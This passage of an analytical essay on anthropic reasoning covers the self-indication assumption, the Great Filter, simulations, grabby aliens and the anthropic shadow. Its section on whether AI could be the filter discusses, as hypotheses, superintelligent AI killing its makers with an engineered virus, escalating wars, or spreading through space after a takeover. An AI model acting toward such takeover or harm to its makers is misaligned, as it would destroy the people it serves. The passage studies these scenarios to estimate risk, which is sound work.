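M drops out of the calculation. Alice learns only that the universe has at least one observer. In Xu's example, with enough stars, that is practically certain for every value of p from 10^-10 to 1, so the probability of each order of magnitude stays at 10%.

This works as long as the only observers are people at our stage. But the filter argument is about whether civilisations expand, and an expanding civilisation could have vastly more inhabitants than all the others together. If those inhabitants belong in M, the probability that Alice exists still rises in proportion to p, but M hardly changes, since Xu's example fixes the number of expanding civilisations. The likelihood is then proportional to p, as under SIA, and the probability of the top order of magnitude returns to 90%. Brewer and colleagues say that the reference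 class must be at least as large as the question requires, and a question about expansion seems to require including the inhabitants of expanding civilisations. Their rule stops Alice from deducing that life is common, but it also keeps the 1/N factor of the Doomsday argument, which can again favour a late filter.

### Failing to expand is not dying

The quantity q is only the share of civilisations that expand. A civilisation might stay at home because it destroyed itself, because travel between stars is too hard, or because it did not want to leave. A catastrophe need not prevent expansion, since an AI that killed its makers might spread through space in their place.

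Suppose you are 90% confident that nearly every civilisation at our stage expands. You give 5% each to two other theories: that all but one in a million destroy themselves, and that all but one in a million live on peacefully around their own stars. SIA multiplies the odds of each of these theories against the first by a million. The probability of expansion drops to less than one in 100,000, but the other two theories remain equally likely, so the probability of self-destruction rises from 5% to 50%. If you had thought staying at home nine times as likely as self-destruction, the probability of self-destruction would have risen only to about 10%.

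Olson and Ord concluded that the failures could not all be harmless. They split q into q₁, the chance of surviving until expansion is possible, and q₂, the chance of expanding after that. If your priors for the two are independent, the rule divides each prior by its own variable, which makes you more pessimistic about both.

That result assumes that civilisations like ours could always be more common than they are. The assumption fails if travel between stars is so difficult that the sky would look empty even with a civilisation around every star, because killing some of them off would then make no more room for people like us. Under the paper's equations, if someone is certain from the start that expansion is impossible, her prior stays unchanged, including her prior for survival. So the more weight you put on expansion being nearly impossible, the less SIA changes your estimate of whether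 we will die.

The argument also does not establish when a late filter would act, which could be at any time between now and when we would otherwise have set out for other galaxies. A reader of an early LessWrong post replied to the harmless explanations that a species stuck on its planet for thousands of years would probably find some way to go extinct. That may be true, but it would not much raise an estimate of the risk over the next thirty years.

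### How presumptuous the argument is

The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who tells physicists that SIA has already settled which of their theories is true. The filter argument uses the same reasoning. In Xu's example, a universe where every star produces a civilisation and a universe where one star in ten billion does start out equally likely. SIA then makes the first ten billion times likelier than the second, without any new evidence from astronomy or biology.

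Grace illustrates the strength of the effect in a passage that Xu quotes. She supposes that we give a probability of only one in a billion to half of the filter lying ahead, and otherwise expect the future part to be no stronger than a factor of ten. She says that after applying SIA we would still be fairly confident of the large future filter. This is correct if, say, one star in 10^22 leads to an expanding civilisation. One star in 10^11 then gets as far as we have if half of the filter is ahead, compared with one in 10^21 if only a factor of ten is ahead. The first case has ten billion times as many civilisations like ours, so SIA turns odds of one in a billion into odds of ten to one in favour.

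Factors this large would be hard to outweigh with evidence about the origin of life. If chemists reported that life begins on only one suitable planet in 10^20, there might be one chance in a million that they were wrong and life was common. A follower of SIA would multiply the odds that they were wrong by up to 10^20. Even if a late filter strong enough to explain the silence also had a prior probability of one in a million, she would conclude that the chemists were almost certainly wrong.

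Giving larger universes a lower prior, as Olum suggests, does not help here, because both universes can be the same size and differ only in how many of their planets are inhabited. An infinite universe is also a difficulty for SIA, since every theory then gives infinitely many people in our situation. Olson and Ord avoid this by counting observers per unit of volume, which is sensible but goes beyond SIA as usually stated.

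A forecaster who raises her estimate of extinction because of the filter argument must also accept SIA's other implications, such as that biochemists need not bother with their experiments. They don't show that SIA is false, and the rival rules have embarrassing cases of their own.

### Whether the empty sky needs a late filter

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) conclude in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that, without SIA, we can infer very little about our future from our failure to find other civilisations. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between that failure and the expectation that a galaxy with so many stars should be full of civilisations. They think the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses together as if they were certain.

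"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance of a civilisation per star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If you take the midpoint, 0.1, for each, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about a hundred civilisations, and the probability that it has none is around 4 × 10^-44. If you instead keep the uncertainty by drawing each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product very small.

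Most of the uncertainty in the real factors concerns the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a distribution whose standard deviation is fifty orders of magnitude. Before counting the lack of any sign of aliens as evidence, they get a 52% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. Counting it raises the first to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%. The low ends come from hearing nothing from nearby stars, and the high ends from nobody having settled our part of the galaxy.

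They find that the silence should most reduce our estimate of the factor we knew least about, the fraction of planets on which life starts. Depending on the observation, the median estimate for that fraction falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by a factor of two at most. The filter is therefore probably behind us, and the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. They say this could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that a civilisation becomes detectable also turned out to be radically uncertain.

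Some biologists and astronomers do want to narrow it. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the view that our evolution had to pass through several extremely improbable steps, and treats its objection as a reason to doubt the Great Filter altogether. But if p is larger than people thought and nobody has expanded, an obstacle after our stage becomes more likely, with or without SIA. For the same reason, as the paper notes, finding traces of ancient life on Mars would be bad news by Hanson's reasoning.

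Sandberg and colleagues do not refute Grace's argument, because it depends on SIA, which they do not apply. They explain the silence by the large probability that life is extraordinarily rare, and SIA removes that probability. If one theory makes life 10^50 times rarer than another, SIA lowers its relative odds by a factor of up to 10^50. Finnveden tested this with a deliberately more pessimistic version of their distribution, in which life typically starts on one planet in 10^100. After he applied SIA and accounted for the empty sky, his median was one expanding civilisation for about every 3 × 10^16 planets. The wide uncertainty that dissolves the paradox for Sandberg and colleagues also allows SIA to shift the estimate this far. Ord co-wrote one paper with reassuring conclusions and another with alarming ones, and the main difference is whether they use SIA.

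### Objections to the inference itself

Stuart Armstrong at first agreed with Grace but soon published a retraction, *SIA won't doom you*. He pointed out that we know the galaxy's rough age. A civilisation that appeared two thousand years after its galaxy formed would have no reason to suspect a filter, since it would probably be the first, whereas one that saw an empty galaxy after a trillion years would have overwhelming evidence for one. So we should count only civilisations that reach our stage at about the same time as we did, and we can't infer directly from their number what happens next.

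He also argued that the result depends on the prior. He considered two worlds with an early filter, one of which has twice as many civilisations like ours as the other, and two worlds with a late filter that differ in the same way. If each has a prior probability of 1/4, SIA raises the more populous world of each pair to 1/3 and lowers the other to 1/6, so the probability of a late filter stays at 1/2. With a different prior, which gives an early filter a probability of only 1/10, SIA raises that probability to 5/41, about 12%.

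Grace replied that for a world of any given size, SIA does favour a late filter. An early filter lets fewer planets reach our stage, so Armstrong has to give an early-filter world more planets for it to have as many civilisations as a late-filter one. There seems to be no reason for the universe to be larger when its filter comes early. On the first point, she said that knowing the date makes no difference if the proportions of early and late failures are steady over time. If many civilisations are at our stage now, many were probably at our stage long ago, and those earlier ones have had time to expand.

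Armstrong's best counterexample is a galaxy in which life everywhere takes several billion years to get going and faces no filter, so civilisations like ours are all appearing at once. SIA favours that galaxy too, although nobody in it is doomed. However, the civilisations would have to appear at oddly similar times, because a head start of even a few million years would let one of them cross the galaxy. Finnveden thought sudden late increases in life had a small prior probability that was hard to quantify, and accepted that SIA would raise it a good deal. Armstrong ultimately expected SIA to raise the chance of doom slightly, but did not calculate by how much. Olson and Ord later published calculations that give a large effect for anyone who takes low values of q seriously.

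Another LessWrong post, *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, argued that the number of civilisations should not matter, because only one of them could contain you. You know a great deal about Earth, down to the composition of its soil, and no alien within any reasonable distance shares that knowledge. The post's author later withdrew the objection. He had been comparing "the filter is early and you exist on Earth" with "the filter is late and you exist on Earth", so both hypotheses already included the evidence that should distinguish them. Suppose there are four planets, and life arises on one of them if the filter is early and on all four if it is late. The probability that it arises on Earth is 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second. The SIA update is exactly this factor of four, and it doesn't require anyone else to be like you.

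### Simulated people

Xu and Shulman accept SIA in their reply but use it to argue against Grace's conclusion. Her argument assumes that everyone who seems to be at our stage really is. A civilisation that had spread across galaxies might run computer simulations of earlier times, whose inhabitants could not tell that they were simulated. Under SIA those people count, because for all you know you are one of them.

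A civilisation that dies at our stage runs no such simulations. Xu supposes that an expanding civilisation would simulate, per galaxy, a trillion times as many people in our apparent situation as would really live in a galaxy full of civilisations that all fail. Other things being equal, SIA then favours the universe with expansion and simulations by a trillion to one. Doubts about whether simulations are feasible, or whether anyone in them would be conscious, make little difference, because even a one-in-a-million chance that both are true leaves odds of a million to one.

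Including simulations therefore reverses the direction in which SIA shifts estimates of q. Simulated people are most numerous when expanding civilisations control nearly all the resources within reach, which takes about one such civilisation in each region that it could fill. Having more of them than that makes little difference. Xu concludes that a follower of SIA should think she is in a simulation run by an expanding civilisation, and should have no strong view about late filters in the world outside it. He does not recommend believing this, but argues that anyone willing to reason like the presumptuous philosopher about the filter has no good reason not to do the same about simulations. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* finds the same reversal in a detailed model. Without simulations, about 2.5% of civilisations expand in the world to which SIA gives the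 most weight, but SIA no longer implies doom once simulations are included.

A commenter on Cook's model objected that it still implies doom for us. Detailed simulations of a young civilisation would take less computing power than simulations of one that fills galaxies, so if we are simulated, somebody will probably switch us off before we get far. If we assume we are not simulated, the simulated people are no longer counted and Grace's argument applies as before. Cook accepted this but wanted to distinguish the two kinds of doom, which seems right, because forecasters estimating the risk of a catastrophe don't usually include the risk that somebody will shut down a simulation we live in.

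Our efforts to avoid extinction may decide what happens to a galaxy if we are not simulated, but they achieve little if we live in a short simulation. Someone who cares mainly about the long-run future might therefore act as though she were not simulated, even if she thinks she probably is, and the argument for a late filter would then apply again.

But Finnveden shows that the same attention to stakes also weakens the late filter argument's effect on priorities. Suppose you find two theories equally likely before using SIA. On the first, a region of space produces one civilisation like ours, with an even chance of expanding. On the second, it produces a million, each with a one in two million chance. SIA makes the second theory a million times likelier than the first. Suppose also that good policy would raise a civilisation's chance of expanding by a tenth of its current value. That adds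 five percentage points on the first theory and a millionth of that on the second. The higher probability and the smaller benefit cancel, so your priorities should follow the odds you held before using SIA.

The cancellation applies only to decisions made by someone who values the long-run future in this way. It doesn't change the probability that a person should assign to being killed. Xu and Finnveden both prefer Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and takes account of everyone who is making the same choice. On that view, our existence may be a reason to act differently, but it isn't a reason for a forecaster to raise her estimate.

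## Whether AI could be the Great Filter

If something stops nearly every civilisation at our stage, AI is an obvious candidate. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that superintelligent AI ends almost all technical civilisations, so they send out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years.

Garrett, an astronomer, thinks that every civilisation goes through the same race between AI and settling other planets. AI improves quickly because its progress depends mainly on data and computing power, and it could overtake its makers within decades. A self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take centuries, and until one exists, a single disaster can kill everybody.

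He describes two such disasters. Rival groups may hand weapons and defence decisions to AI, which could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Or a superintelligence may come to see its makers as a waste of energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

To compare this idea with observations, Garrett uses the Drake equation. It estimates the number N of civilisations in our galaxy that are now sending radio signals, by multiplying the rate at which they appear by the number of years L for which they transmit. With optimistic values for the chances of life, intelligence and technology, one new civilisation appears every hundred years:

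N ≈ 0.01 × L

If L is 100 to 200 years, then N is 1 or 2, so it is unsurprising that radio searches have found nobody. But L can be small without civilisations dying out. The title of *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) attributes the narrow window for detection to technological acceleration, and a civilisation that stopped using radio would also become undetectable to radio searches.

Garrett's optimistic rate also creates a problem for him. At one civilisation per century, about 50 million would have arisen in our galaxy over the last five billion years. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that a single civilisation with self-maintaining machines in space could reach all the stars accessible to it within about ten million years. So even if all 50 million died young, practically none of them can have left behind an AI that went on to spread.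 Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of any such civilisation as further evidence of a filter, but the only reason he gives for the machines to stop is a war that destroys them too.

### Expanding AI and the empty sky

Robin Hanson had noticed the difficulty long before, writing in a blog post about the filter that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis based a LessWrong post on this remark, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"). An AI that killed its makers and then spread in search of matter and energy would be as visible as its makers would have been if they had spread instead. If this were the usual fate of civilisations like ours, we should see the results, or an AI should already have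 taken over our planet.

Katja Grace had made the same point about SIA in a short 2010 post, *sia says ai is no big threat*. If an AI from Earth took over the reachable universe, our star would have passed the entire filter, and we would be the first civilisation within reach to do so. SIA counts against this for the same reason it counts against peaceful expansion. Grace concluded that we are also less likely to "horribly colonize" space than we thought.

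Without SIA, the objection is weaker. Lewis mentions the possibility that only one planet in 10^100 produces intelligent life, while one civilisation in ten gets through the arrival of superhuman AI safely. The sky would then be empty, and AI would still be extremely dangerous. The objection rules out combining two popular beliefs, that most of the filter lies ahead and that expanding AI is the main danger there. Greater confidence in one should reduce your confidence in the other.

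A commenter on Lewis's post doubted that anyone had seriously used AI to explain the silence, since robotic civilisations everywhere would all have to choose to stay at home. Garrett has since done so. Futurism's *Filter This* also quotes a researcher, Bailey, who considers out-of-control AI a likely candidate for the filter. But Bailey warns against signalling to alien AIs too, because they may come looking for resources, including ours. AIs that travelled in search of resources would not explain the silence well.

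Another commenter thought that AIs might spread too fast for anyone to see them coming. Our galaxy is 100,000 light years across. An AI crossing it at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive only about 100 years after the light from its departure, so its victims would have at most a century to notice it. Almost every civilisation still in existence would therefore see no sign of AIs, even if many were on their way.

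This observation selection effect weakens Hanson's remark that the AI "should be visible", but it doesn't save the hypothesis that AI is the Great Filter. If such AIs were common, one of them would probably have reached Earth before humans evolved, and most civilisations with empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do. SIA lowers the probability of expanding AI because such AI would leave few people in our position, whether or not they could have seen it coming.

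### An invented example

Suppose that almost all civilisations at our stage share one fate, and you don't know which. If they or their AIs go on to expand, there is room for only a thousandth as many civilisations at our stage as there would be otherwise. The priors in this table are invented.

| Shared fate | Before SIA | Relative number of civilisations at our stage | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
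| The civilisation expands | 50% | 1 | 0.2% |
| Expanding takeover by AI | 20% | 1 | 0.1% |
| AI catastrophe without expansion | 5% | 1,000 | 16.6% |
| Extinction from another cause | 5% | 1,000 | 16.6% |
| Survival without expansion | 20% | 1,000 | 66.5% |

The update lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe of either kind from 25% to about 17%. But if we assume that these catastrophes kill everyone, it slightly raises the probability of extinction from all causes, from 30% to about 33%. The biggest change is in the probability of surviving but never leaving, which more than triples.

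Replacing the factor of a thousand with a million would barely change these results, because once SIA has nearly eliminated the two expanding fates, the other three split the probability in proportion to their priors. The results depend mainly on how much of the original 25% for AI catastrophe was for AIs that don't spread. Keeping the other priors fixed gives the following.

| Share of AI catastrophe that involves no expansion | AI catastrophe before SIA | AI catastrophe after SIA |
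|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.1% |
| A fifth, as in the example | 25% | 17% |
| A third | 25% | 25% |
| Half | 25% | 33% |
| All | 25% | 50% |

With these priors, SIA raises the estimated probability of AI catastrophe only if more than a third of that probability comes from AIs that never spread. SIA should therefore make people less worried about an AI that seeks resources without limit, but more worried about one that wrecks civilisation and then stops.

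A large share is harder to justify than it looks, because the fate has to be nearly universal. Suppose that AI always destroys its makers and that one such AI in ten spreads. Ninety per cent of AI catastrophes then involve no expansion, but a tenth of all civilisations still produce an AI that fills the space around them. SIA penalises this theory by a factor of a hundred compared with one on which only one civilisation in a thousand does so. To count towards the second column of probabilities that SIA favours, a theory must explain why practically no AI anywhere spreads.

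### AIs that stay home, hide or burn out

An AI's goals might keep it from spreading into space. One commenter on Lewis's post imagined an AI instructed to keep everyone on Earth happy for as long as the sun lasts. It could stimulate everyone's pleasure centres, find a way to blow up the sun to complete its task, and then shut down. Others replied that an AI trying to maximise its chance of success would still send out probes in case its plan to destroy the sun went wrong. Extra resources are useful for almost any goal, so an AI that leaves them alone probably has a goal that specifically limits it. Some AIs may well have such goals, but it is hard to believe that all of them do.

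Ivliev discusses a different reason, which he attributes to Sergey Popov. Civilisations may delegate their big decisions to AI, and a rational AI may see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that an AI would also have practical reasons to expand, such as keeping copies of its knowledge in case of disaster. Expansion would also need very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10^13 joules of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could supply within hours.

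He expects this expansion to be quiet, with small probes and little waste heat. AIs may also prefer to hide if each fears that an older one will destroy any rival it notices. But large-scale use of starlight is hard to conceal, so a hidden AI would leave most of that energy to others.

SIA's effect on the estimate depends on whether the AI leaves room for new civilisations, regardless of whether astronomers can see the AI. Quiet machines that occupied every useful planet would prevent people like us from appearing, just as noisy ones would. If they left young planets alone, there could be as many civilisations at our stage as if nobody had expanded, and SIA would not lower the probability of takeover. In the example, assigning the whole 20% for expanding takeover to this case would raise the final estimate of AI catastrophe to 50%. Ivliev draws the opposite conclusion from quiet expansion.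 He would expect some artefacts in or near the solar system if even one old civilisation had reached this level nearby, and infers from their absence that probably none did.

The machines might also fail to outlive their makers. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes that falling populations are the filter. Machines take over more of the work as people disappear, but remain unconscious tools and stop when nobody is left to use them. He suggests that if machines did become conscious, we would see them colonising the universe. It is unclear why consciousness should make the difference, since an unconscious machine could also spread if it could repair itself, obtain materials and follow an old instruction to build more probes.

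### Wars, pandemics and different fates

AI could cause a catastrophe that it doesn't survive, such as Garrett's nuclear war, or a pandemic that somebody designs with an AI's help while the AI still needs people to run its power stations. The objection about visible AI doesn't apply to these cases. The LessWrong post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* also allows that self-annihilation may be what limits civilisations, but treats this as a very different danger from AIs that consume resources without limit.

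Whether such a disaster counts as an AI catastrophe or as extinction from another cause is partly a matter of convention. If AI accounts for half of the 5% assigned to other extinctions in the example, counting that half as AI catastrophe raises the prior for AI catastrophe to 27.5% and the final figure from 17% to 25%, even though the risks themselves are the same.

A war must also be unusually destructive to act as a filter. One that killed 90% of humanity would be an AI catastrophe by the definition used here, but survivors could rebuild over the next ten thousand years and then expand, a tiny delay compared with the age of the galaxy. SIA therefore raises the probability of disasters that are final or keep recurring, but not of those from which most civilisations recover.

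All these figures are based on the assumption that every civilisation meets the same fate. If you knew instead that the percentages were frequencies, with half of all civilisations expanding, a fifth losing everything to an expanding AI, and so on, SIA would not change them, because they would be known chances. Your estimate of AI catastrophe would stay at 25%.

In practice you would be unsure which picture is right, and SIA strongly shifts your confidence towards a shared fate. If you begin 99% confident in the fixed frequencies and 1% confident in a shared fate, you end up about 68% confident in a shared fate, because some of the shared fates leave so many more civilisations at our stage. Your estimate of AI catastrophe then falls to about 19%. One reason to expect a shared fate is that every civilisation faces the same physics and perhaps the same difficulties in controlling a superior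 intelligence. But politics and timing surely differ between planets.

### Grabby aliens

In the argument so far, the empty sky is a sign that expansion is rare. But *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) suggests that expanding civilisations may already hold nearly half the universe. The paper calls these civilisations "grabby", meaning that each one spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another displaces it.

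"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" starts from the date at which humanity appeared. It assumes that evolution must complete several hard steps, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in time T is then proportional to T^n. With six steps, the paper's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Most stars last longer than the sun, some about two thousand times as long, so we should expect most civilisations to appear around small stars in the very distant future. Over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

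Hanson and colleagues offer an explanation for why we arrived so early in the universe's history. If "grabby" civilisations, which expand and take over the space around them, will fill the universe soon in cosmic terms, later civilisations like ours will have nowhere to evolve. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have evolved early, before the universe filled up.

The model has two other inputs besides the number of hard steps. The first is our own date, which indicates roughly how often grabby civilisations appear, assuming it is a typical date for one to begin. The second is the lack of visible aliens, which indicates how fast these civilisations expand. If they expanded at less than about a third of the speed of light, we should probably see some of their regions, which would look enormous in the sky. If they expand much faster, they have already taken most of the places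 from which they could be seen. The resulting estimates are that they now control 40% to 50% of the volume of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

Some of these expanders could be AIs that killed their makers, which Tristan Cook's replication explicitly allows for. The empty sky is therefore good evidence against frequent takeovers in our neighbourhood, but is compatible with many in distant galaxies.

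How much danger lies ahead of us depends on a separate quantity, R, the number of quiet civilisations for each one that becomes grabby. If we are typical, our chance of giving rise to a grabby civilisation is 1/R. We can't infer R from the date at which we appeared, because the deadline depends only on how many civilisations become grabby, not on what share of all civilisations they make up. When one of the authors polled his Twitter followers about humanity's chance, the median answer corresponded to an R of about 2.5, or a 40% chance. SIA makes larger values of R more probable, in proportion to R.

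On the model's middle estimate, the ratio R must exceed about ten thousand for even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. If quiet civilisations last a million years, R must exceed ten million for one to be active now, and the required ratio rises as their lifetime falls. Garrett's civilisations last at most 200 years, a five-thousandth of a million years, so R would have to exceed 50 billion for the galaxy to contain one or two of them, as he has it. This makes the earlier difficulty much worse, because fewer than one civilisation in 50 billion could then end in expansion, whether by the civilisation itself or by its AI.

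Cook's replication found that the inference from our date depends on the rule for reasoning about observers. Under SIA, he was almost certain that there will be many grabby civilisations in the part of the universe we could reach. Under SSA, with civilisations like ours as the reference class, he was about 85% confident that there will be none. SSA favours theories on which our date and our planet are typical. Both would be typical if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, which is a simpler explanation than a deadline.

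Hanson answered in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that his paper had already allowed for this alternative. He also objected to Cook's priors, whose median for the longest time a planet can stay habitable is about 10 billion years, whereas the median lifetime of actual planets is 5,000 billion years. With a much broader prior, Cook still found about a 60% chance of less than one grabby civilisation per observable universe. Hanson replied that the prior on hard steps was still low and that such rare aliens impose no deadline, so the result could not show that his explanation fails.

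The dispute is mostly about red dwarf stars and the history of life on Earth, and a forecaster who knew the answer would still not know whether AI is dangerous. There is less disagreement about the late filter. When Cook applied SIA and left out simulated people, he reached the same rule that Olson and Ord had derived for the share of civilisations that expand.

### When a late filter would act

Even if the Great Filter is still ahead of us, it may be far off. Hanson and colleagues allow a civilisation like ours about ten million years to become grabby. If the danger were spread evenly over such a period, hardly any of it would fall within the lifetime of anyone now alive. Garrett's figure of 200 years would make the danger urgent, but it comes from his expectations about AI and space travel, not from SIA.

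Fast progress in AI could shorten the period by making expansion possible sooner. Machines don't need air or food, and Ivliev points to companies that are planning to move computing into space. In June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a satellite with about 120 kilowatts of computing power, ahead of an application to launch up to a million of them. The company also plans to manufacture on the Moon in the longer term. Ivliev treats these plans as ambitions that may fail. But if self-maintaining machines could set out for other stars within a century, any late filter would have to stop them within that time.

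Suppose the SIA filter argument persuades you that Earth has a 98% chance of never expanding, and you assume that the only cause would be extinction, with the same risk every year. If expansion is ten thousand years away, the chance of extinction in the next 30 years is about 1.2%. If it is a hundred years away, the chance is 69%.

This calculation holds the total risk fixed and concentrates it in a shorter period. It is equally reasonable to hold the yearly risk fixed. At 0.1% a year, about 90% of civilisations survive for a hundred years, but only one in 22,000 survives for ten thousand years. SIA then favours the longer wait by about 20,000 to 1, because a longer wait leaves far more room for civilisations like ours. The risk over the next 30 years is 3% whichever wait is correct, so the update doesn't change it.

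The effect on a near-term forecast depends on what the forecaster was unsure about. The self-indication assumption (SIA) can raise her estimate enormously if she was unsure how dangerous each year is. If she was instead unsure how long expansion into space will take, SIA makes her doubt that AI will soon make interstellar expansion possible. Given strong evidence that it will, she would have to conclude either that this century is very dangerous or that civilisations could expand but don't.

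Surviving the arrival of superhuman AI would cancel the part of the SIA update that concerns that stage, just as starting to expand would cancel the whole update. SIA divides the prior probability of each possible survival rate for civilisations at that stage by the rate itself, and the evidence of our own survival would multiply it by the same rate. The pessimism about any later, independent stage would remain.

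## The anthropic shadow: whether survival hides past risk

The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could have survived to observe. If the argument from it is right, forecasters take too much comfort from humanity's survival so far. The argument can start from Earth's geological record, whereas the SIA filter argument needed a theory about other civilisations and the observation that we see no sign of them.

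### The 2010 model

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, consider a single past period in which a very destructive event might have happened. P is the probability of the event, and Q, the survival chance, is the probability that observers like us still exist after it. The model assumes that we would exist if the event didn't happen.

Their example is a supervolcanic eruption with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Picture 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption strikes 500 of them and leaves observers on only 50, while the other 500 planets are unharmed. Observers now exist on 550 planets, and only one in 11 of those planets has an eruption in its past. In general, by Bayes' rule:

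P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues divide the true probability P by this result to get what they call the overconfidence parameter:

P ÷ [PQ / (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

In the example, this comes to 0.55/0.1, or 5.5, so they conclude that the actual probability of such an eruption is 5.5 times our initial estimate. The factor depends mainly on how deadly the event is.

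| Survival chance (Q) | Factor if P = 0.5 | Factor if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 99 |

For rare events, the factor is close to 1/Q, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore place no trust in estimates from the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone. The factor is close to 1 for disasters that nearly always leave survivors. The anthropic shadow would not hide a past takeover that left people alive.

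"Anthropic Shadow" applies the idea mostly to natural hazards. The bias should affect hazards that could have destroyed our species or its predecessors, that are poorly understood, and whose frequency we estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and very strong solar flares all qualify to some degree. Other evidence can reduce the bias. For example, astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes and watch stars explode in other galaxies.

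Ćirković and colleagues list AI among human-made existential risks, but they say that we can rarely learn much about such risks from the statistics of deep history. So even if their factor were right, a forecaster would have no long record of superhuman AI to multiply by it.

Ćirković and colleagues discuss one exception, involving particle accelerators, which some people have worried might set off a process that destroys the Earth. The physicists Hut and Rees replied that cosmic rays already hit the Earth and the Moon with far more energy than any accelerator could reach in the near future, and both have survived for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this should not reassure anyone, because Q is zero for such a disaster and we would find an intact Earth however great the danger.

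### Survival is evidence too

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against any such correction. He extends the model to many generations, with a chance P of an eruption before each one and a chance Q that life survives each eruption. Jack, a member of the nth generation, knows Q but not P, and he studies the geological record to see how often eruptions have happened. Thomas thinks that if the record is long enough, Jack should conclude that P is close to the observed frequency.

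He accepts that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than you would expect from the true rate. But life's long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose, for example, that Jack belongs to the eleventh generation, that Q is 0.1, and that he finds traces of exactly one eruption. He is choosing between the theory that P is 1/2 and the theory that P is 1/11. Imagine a million planets where P is 1/2 and a million where P is 1/11.

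| | P = 1/2 | P = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets where life reaches the eleventh generation | 1,393 | 391,035 |
| Of those, planets with exactly one past eruption | 537 | 38,554 |

Life is about 281 times as likely to last that long if P is 1/11 as it is if P is 1/2. Among the planets where it does last, a record with one eruption is 3.9 times as common if P is 1/2 (39% of survivors, in the first column) as it is if P is 1/11 (10%, in the second). This bias worries Ćirković and colleagues, and it is real. But 281 divided by 3.9 is 72, so Jack's evidence as a whole favours the lower rate by 72 to 1. If he began with even odds, he should now be nearly 99% confident that P is 1/11, the frequency he observed.

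He would get the same 72 to 1 from an ordinary coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses. The deadliness of eruptions makes no difference, because every planet in the bottom row had one eruption that life had to survive. That multiplies both columns by Q and leaves their ratio unchanged.

*Anthropic Shadow* contains the same result in a less obvious form. Ćirković and colleagues extend their model to N possible disasters, each of which happens with probability α and is lethal with probability β. The probability that an observer exists and sees k disasters in the past is

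P(k, observer | α, β) = [N! / (k!(N − k)!)] × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

Only the last factor involves lethality, and it doesn't contain α. With their uniform prior, the estimate of α is therefore the same as the estimated chance of heads for a coin that landed heads k times in N tosses. Under their more general model, there is no reason to multiply the observed frequency by 5.5 or any other number.

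### What the 5.5 measures

The figure of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows P, but Jack is trying to estimate it. If he knew that P was 1/2 and that life had survived, he should expect to find eruptions in about one generation in 11, which is 5.5 times fewer than the true rate implies. Because he instead knows the frequency and wants to find P, he has to compare theories that give P different values, and survival was much more likely under some of them than under others.

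The mistake is easy to make because part of the reasoning is correct. Suppose Jack takes his planet's survival for granted and only then learns that the frequency is 1/11. That frequency is strong evidence that P is about 1/2, and the longer the record, the stronger the evidence. But a longer record also means that life survived longer, which should have made him more confident, before he learned the frequency, that P was close to zero.

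Thomas compares this to neglecting the base rate in a medical test. Suppose a doctor is 99.9% sure that a patient has a disease, but the test comes back negative. Only 1% of people with the disease test negative, while practically everyone without it does. The result is strong evidence against the disease, but it only lowers the odds that she has it from 999:1 to about 10:1. Someone who looked only at the test would conclude that she was almost certainly healthy.

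### Why it doesn't matter that Jack might not have existed

Many people still feel that this leaves something out. Someone who tosses a coin will be there to see either result, but Jack could never have found a fatal eruption in his past. The fishing net with six-inch holes seems similar, since it could never have caught a small fish.

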